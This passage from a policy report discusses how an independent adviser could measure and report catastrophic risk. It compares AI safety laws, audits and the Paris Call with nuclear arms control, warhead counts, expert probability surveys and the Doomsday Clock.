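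But "low" doesn't specify an amount of risk, so if METR gave the same verdict in 2027, nobody could tell whether the risk had halved or grown tenfold. The verdict also rested mainly on limited capability, and that reason is weakening quickly as time horizons double every few months. Such a judgement might need renewing with every major model, whereas a gap in a country's emissions plans usually looks much the same a year later.

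METR's verdict is also hard to summarise in a headline. Mowshowitz's attempt was "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A company can quote the second half of that, and its critics can quote the first. Ministers have much less room to quote selectively from the Climate Change Committee's line on adaptation, "Not a single outcome scored as good".

Secrecy is a harder problem. METR had much closer access for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts targeted information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR published a table of what it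 could and could not discuss. But readers then have to trust METR, much as they have to trust the Bank of England about its tolerance for risk.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science can support it, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check. A new adviser would face the same problems, however much legal power it had.

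A verdict could do more of what a measured shortfall does if the reviewer set the standard in advance and graded each claim separately. "The evidence supports five of the eight claims" is short enough for a headline, and the figure would be comparable with next year's. However, the figure would count gaps in an argument rather than measure the danger. Companies would also try to improve their results by adding easy claims, so the reviewer would need to write the list of claims.

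### What the laws require of companies

By late 2026 the EU, California and New York had each turned some of these ideas into law. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the other two already apply. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
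| Training compute that brings a model under the law | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test models | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same as California |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
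| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe | None | None | None |

California's law comes closest to a risk limit, because it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. But the risk only has to be "foreseeable and material" to count, and the law does not say how likely a catastrophe must be before a company should hold back a model.

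The EU code leaves each company that signs it to set its own acceptable level of risk. The company must define measurable risk tiers, explain which ones it considers acceptable and why, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. This is like letting a chancellor write the fiscal rules, except that the Commission can challenge the explanation and has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

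California also has a rule similar to comply-or-explain. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore still loosen a threshold if it does so publicly, and the law does not require anyone to judge whether its reasons are good.

These laws may encourage vague promises. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a precise commitment carries a legal risk that a general one does not. In the High Court case on climate adaptation, the judge's remark about specific objectives gave ministers a similar reason to stay vague. There is already some sign of this at Anthropic, which, according to Calvin's list, created a second, weaker document, a frontier compliance framework, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended this, too, as necessary for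 flexibility. A legal minimum standard would reduce the advantage of promising little.

### The Paris Call and duties on governments

President Macron's office, the Élysée, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The copy in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including the UK's, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

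Signatories of the Paris Call promise to create a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, and developers promise to build ways to shut their models down. But the text contains no common risk limit, deadlines or penalties. It provides for outside testing only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves companies a lot of discretion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power. That criticism seems right, though a shared method of testing would have to come before any shared limit.

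Nearly all the duties in the three laws fall on companies, so a company could meet every one of them while ministers ignored all of an independent adviser's recommendations. If an adviser found that half of all AI companies had inadequate safety cases, regulators might have grounds to fine those companies, but no minister would have missed a target.

Europe has the closest thing to an adviser on AI. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission may then investigate, but the Act does not require it to follow the panel's view or to explain publicly why it disagrees. This arrangement is weaker than the comply-or-explain duty the EU places on finance ministers.

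The Paris Call includes a few promises by governments that an adviser could check. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also promise secure channels for whistleblowers. An adviser in Britain could report each year on whether ministers had kept these promises, much as bereaved families track the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations.

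Parliament could go further and give ministers targets for their own performance. These could cover the share of leading models that AISI tests before their British release, the number of days it takes to publish the results, and the share of serious incidents that officials investigate within a month. Each would be easy to measure and largely within the government's control, if Parliament also made companies cooperate. Comply-or-explain would then have some force, because a minister who refused to hire more testers would have to defend a growing backlog. But the government could meet all three targets while models became more dangerous, so the adviser would still need to publish its own judgement of the risk.

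## Nuclear war: warhead counts, expert probabilities and the Doomsday Clock

For 15 years, the New START treaty limited how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia could deploy and gave each country the right to inspect the other's. It expired in February 2026. AI policy still has no agreed limit on dangerous systems with a similar right of inspection. The number of deployed weapons is much easier to measure than the chance that someone will use them.

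### What can be counted

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate each country's arsenal in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm.

| Warheads, January 2026 | US | Russia | UK | Other six | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including retired | 5,042 | 5,420 | 225 | 1,500 | 12,187 |
| Available for use | 3,700 | 4,400 | 225 | 1,420 | 9,745 |
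| Deployed on missiles or at active bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | 120 | 326 | 4,012 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

The world total of nuclear warheads fell by 54 in a year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. The number available for use rose by 131. Russia accounts for 91 of those, largely because SIPRI revised its estimate of the country's short-range weapons. An adviser who reported the whole rise as a year's deterioration would therefore overstate how much the situation had worsened. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600, which exceeds SIPRI's figure by 200, almost the size of the British arsenal.

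Stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium limit how many more weapons a country could build. The world has about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium in weapons or available for them. Russia holds an estimated 88 tonnes, give or take 8. International inspectors treat 8 kg as enough for one bomb, so the uncertainty about Russia's stock alone equals about 1,000 bombs in either direction.

### How New START made a count checkable

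New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). The two countries exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that inspectors could then choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still tell how many there were.

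The treaty allowed up to ten inspections of this kind a year, so large-scale cheating would have been risky. If a country had secretly overloaded one missile in ten, ten random checks a year would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year and an 88% chance within two years.

Over a decade, the two sides carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, about seven a day, according to buzb.uz's *New START expires*. The treaty did well on four of the five tests of an anchor. Inspectors could check the number, readings were frequent, both governments had agreed what counted as a breach, and each government controlled its own total.

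New START's verification system broke down well before the treaty ended. Covid-19 stopped inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States then stopped sharing its data. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that when the treaty expired on 5 February, Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep informally to the main limits. FAS's *The Aftermath* notes that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' strategic weapons.

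In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Kristensen and Korda now estimate about 1,596 on its missiles alone. Russia may have added warheads or the estimate may be 3% too high, and outsiders can't tell which. Analysts can count silos and submarines from satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile. NTI, the security organisation that produces the index of pandemic preparedness, warns that losing this information encourages each side to plan for the worst, which could lead both to build more.

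### Would fewer warheads mean less danger?

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, almost six times as many as now. It had less than half the 1986 total in 1962, when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba and, by most accounts, came closer to war with the United States than at any time in the 1980s. The number of warheads is therefore a poor guide to the chance of war from year to year.

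Disarmament advocates have a good case that large arsenals make the worst possible war much worse. More weapons also mean more opportunities for accidents, theft and unauthorised use. Many advocates believe deterrence can fail through bad luck or an irrational leader, and if it does, the size of the arsenals determines how many people die.

Deterrence theorists reply that fear of the worst case prevents war. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that making nuclear war less destructive might make it more likely. He concludes that we often don't know whether a proposal such as cutting arsenals would do more good than harm. Some scholars also credit nuclear weapons with preventing large conventional wars, though we can't test what would have happened over the past 80 years without them.

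How a country arranges its warheads can matter more than how many it has. Suppose it has 400 missiles in silos with one warhead each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. The attacker would need 800 warheads to destroy them all. If the country switched to 30 missiles with ten warheads each, it would have a quarter fewer warheads, but the attacker would need only 60. The country's leaders would then have a strong reason to launch early in a crisis, yet an adviser who counted only warheads would report the change as an improvement.

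Even very deep cuts would leave enough weapons for a catastrophe. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 140,000 people. At that rate, 72 warheads, less than 1% of those now available for use, would kill 10 million. A lower count would therefore mostly limit the size of the largest possible war, and it could either raise or lower the chance of war.

The number of weapons on high alert is probably a better measure of the danger of a mistaken launch than the total number of warheads, because a leader whose missiles are not ready to fire has more time to check a warning. But the United States and Russia have long argued that high alert discourages a surprise attack. In a crisis, two countries that had taken their missiles off alert might also race to put them back on alert.

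### The record, false alarms and near misses

The record since 1945 is compatible with a yearly probability of nuclear use of up to 3.7%, and there are few crises to learn from. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) adds that the only wartime use of nuclear weapons, against Japan, has doubtful relevance today. Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not have forced a surrender by threatening to use them.

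Some researchers build fault trees, as reactor engineers do. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used them to study inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. The invented figures below show how such a calculation works.

1. A false alarm serious enough to reach a president happens once in ten years.
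2. In normal times, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the president believes it and launches.
3. In a crisis, that chance is 1 in 100.
4. The two countries are in a crisis 2% of the time.

The yearly chance of an inadvertent launch is 0.1 × (0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01), or about 1 in 34,000. If a false alarm during a crisis has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a launch, rather than 1 in 100, the yearly chance is seven times higher, about 1 in 4,800. Engineers can record how often a radar gives a false alarm, but nobody has data on how often presidents believe one in a crisis. As with reactors, the model can still help compare remedies, since halving the number of false alarms halves the risk under either assumption.

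Near misses are more common than wars but hard to define. According to a 1980 US Senate report, the American warning system produced 3,703 routine alarms in 18 months. Officers had to evaluate another 147 as possible attacks, and four incidents put bomber and missile crews on higher alert. In 2014 researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, described 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use, the average risk was about 0.3% a year; at 10% each, it was about 3%.

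Participants in a crisis also disagree about how close it came to war. Scouras reports that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put it at no more than 1 in 100. Neither knew when he made his estimate that a Soviet submarine had nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. A yearly count of near misses would also rely on incomplete information, because governments often keep the worst ones secret for decades.

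### Surveys of experts and forecasters

The remaining method is to ask people. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far and collects the results of earlier ones. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political questions that resolve within a year or so.

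| Year | Question | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% |
| | | 23 non-experts | 30% |
| 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% |
| 2015 | A nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 50 security experts | 5% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2100 | 12 nuclear experts | 8% |
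| | | 88 superforecasters | 4% |
| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years, by 2045 | 110 nuclear experts | 5% |
| | | 41 superforecasters | 1% |
| | | 401 members of the public | 10% |

The questions differ too much for the medians to show a trend, and the answers behind each median varied widely. In 2005 they ran from 0 to 100%. No attack came in the next ten years, which disproved only the answers of 100%. In 2024 the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from 0.15% to 2.3%.

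The Carnegie Endowment describes an even wider spread among eight forecasters with excellent records. In March 2022, they estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 20 billion to 1 in 5,000.

Spread evenly over the years to 2045, the experts' 5% is about 1 in 410 a year, and the superforecasters' 1% is about 1 in 2,100. History doesn't show which group is closer, because the world would have had an 82% chance of getting through the past 81 years without such a catastrophe at the experts' rate and a 96% chance at the superforecasters'.

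Both groups' estimates are open to doubt. People who find nuclear war alarming are more likely to make a career of studying it, which could push up the experts' median. Superforecasters rely heavily on how often similar events have happened, which works badly when the event has no real precedent. Their skill on short-range questions also may not carry over to long-range ones. *Long range subjective probability* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. This slightly favours the nuclear experts, though the spread of weapons is much easier to foresee than their use.

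Asking people for probabilities can at least show why they disagree. Scoblic, a nuclear expert who worked on the Senate's approval of New START, was somewhat reluctant to estimate the odds of nuclear war, but did so to compare his reasoning with that of trained forecasters. The Carnegie Endowment did this on a larger scale in 2024 with 36 experts at three workshops. Starting from a crisis that had killed 25 people, they estimated the likelihood of each step of escalation, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. The estimates varied enormously, but the discussions suggested that governments were neglecting the dangers of a rival putting its nuclear forces on alert and of pressure to escalate after a first nuclear strike.

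Rough probabilities can also influence leaders. In autumn 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The assessment apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that with nuclear weapons even a rise from 5% to 15% mattered. The agencies had no agreed method and no limit to measure the risk against. But they had the president's attention and were advising on a specific decision that week, and an adviser who publishes an annual report would have neither advantage.

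### The same forecasters on pandemics and AI

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people how likely each of several dangers was to kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100. These are their median answers.

| Cause | Experts in that field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | about 3% | about 0.8% |
| AI | about 12% | about 2.1% |

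Experts were more worried than superforecasters about all three risks, and the gap was widest for AI. AI experts gave the highest figure in the table, while superforecasters rated nuclear weapons as the greatest danger. Different experts assessed each risk, so some of the differences between their figures may reflect who goes into each field.

The superforecasters' answers on AI deserve some suspicion. The institute later checked the tournament's questions about AI progress and found that superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Forecasters who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate its danger, though the first error doesn't imply the second.

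An adviser could still use these figures to set priorities. Ten per cent of humanity is about 830 million people, so even a 0.8% chance of losing that many means more than 6 million expected deaths. A government that spends almost nothing on a risk of that size would struggle to justify its spending with any figure in the table. However, the figures would be a poor target for judging policy, because a fall in the experts' median from 5% to 4% next year could reflect better policy, a calmer news cycle or a different group of respondents.

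### What the National Academies concluded

Martin Hellman, an American cryptographer, had long urged scientific bodies to estimate how often nuclear deterrence would fail. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory where Scouras works, credits Hellman's proposal with leading to a study that Congress ordered from the National Academies. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the resulting report, reviewed the methods but produced no estimate of its own.

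The study found that there was little direct evidence about the probability of nuclear war and that analysts often had only expert opinion to rely on. It called the policy relevance of an overall risk figure "unclear" because of the uncertainties. It found narrower questions more promising, such as how often a border detector would miss radioactive material. It also concluded that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones, and easier to explain.

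In a survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought that a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 25%. The median expert estimate was 20% for failsafe reviews, in which each of those states looks for ways its weapons could go off by accident or its leaders could launch by mistake. The median superforecaster's estimates were 15% for the network and 10% for the reviews. According to a later account of the survey, summarised in Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), respondents thought a promise not to use nuclear weapons first was less important than crisis communication.

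People who disagree fivefold about the total risk can therefore nearly agree on what would reduce it. But relative estimates are as hard to check as absolute ones. They may also exaggerate the effect of the policies, because countries would probably already be on better terms if all nine agreed to share a crisis network.

### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the most famous public number about nuclear risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists helped found in 1945, has published the clock since 1947. Midnight stands for global catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been (UChicago News, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026). A board of experts sets the clock each year after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates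 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

The Doomsday Clock has no published formula, and Scouras points out that nobody has defined its scale. The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, so if danger were inversely proportional to the time left, the world would now be 12 times as dangerous. The number of warheads has fallen by about three-quarters since then. Either number could be misleading, but the Bulletin's readers cannot work out what would move the clock another four seconds.

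Scouras has other objections. The clock can't register a short crisis, and it showed no increase in danger during the Cuban missile crisis. The Bulletin may want to promote particular policies as well as describe the threat, and Newsday (2026) calls it an advocacy group. Since 2007 the setting has also covered climate change and biology, and the latest also covers AI, so nobody can tell how much of a change is due to nuclear weapons. Scouras does accept that the clock has followed the broad trends in the nuclear threat.

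The Doomsday Clock is famous, but it doesn't hold anyone to account. News organisations around the world report every change, and the Bulletin publishes its reasons, which this year included three military conflicts in the shadow of nuclear weapons. But no government has agreed to keep the clock at a certain time, so no government has missed a target when it moves. A statutory adviser could copy the clock's fixed announcement date and short verdict, but it would also need to publish its criteria in advance and say which ones its own government had failed to meet.

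### Secrecy and other countries' decisions

Governments keep much of the relevant information secret, sometimes for good reason, since details of a weakness in a submarine or warning system would help an enemy. In 2021 the British government raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 and said it would no longer disclose how many it had. An adviser could verify the number only with access to classified documents, and could not publish its findings without permission.

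The National Academies dealt with secrecy by writing a restricted report and releasing an abbreviated one. Even the public version includes the useful criticism that American agencies often assess parts of the nuclear risk but seldom the whole. Similarly, a British adviser with security clearance could report publicly whether ministers had an up-to-date assessment of the overall risk, without revealing its contents.

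A British minister also has little control over the outcome. The UK owns 2.3% of the warheads available for use, and scrapping the UK's share would not stop a war between India and Pakistan, which fought their most serious conflict in decades in May 2025. When Williams and colleagues asked where a catastrophe would most likely begin, respondents put Russia and NATO first but spread the risk fairly evenly over five regions. The effect of giving up a warhead depends on how other countries respond, unlike the benefit of cutting a tonne of emissions.

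### Measures a national adviser could report

An adviser could partly avoid both problems by checking whether the government had taken precautions within its own power. The levels in this table are examples.

| Measure | What the adviser could publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | Share of unannounced test calls that reach a senior official within ten minutes, for each nuclear-armed state | The other side may answer tests and ignore a real call |
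| Notifications | Share of British missile tests announced to other nuclear powers in advance | Britain tests missiles very rarely |
| Failsafe review | Date of the last full review, and share of its recommendations completed | The findings are secret, and officials could record only easy ones |
| Practice for leaders | Whether the prime minister has rehearsed a false alarm in the past year | A rehearsal lacks the pressure of a real crisis |
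| Openness | Whether the government publishes the size of its stockpile | Publishing a number does not make the weapons safer |

Most of these are capacity indicators or records of work done, and their validity is uncertain. In February 2023, for example, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart and China refused, even though the hotline equipment worked. An adviser should therefore report calls that went unanswered in real incidents separately from test results.

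The failsafe review looks like the most promising item for a British adviser. The median expert in the 2024 survey gave only a 15% chance that all nuclear-armed states would adopt such reviews, but a country can review its own weapons without anyone else's consent. The United States did so in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another review in 2021. One country's review would achieve only part of the 20% reduction that experts expected from reviews by all nine nuclear-armed states. But ministers could not blame Russia for delays, and an adviser could tell Parliament how long ago the last review took place and how many of its recommendations were overdue.
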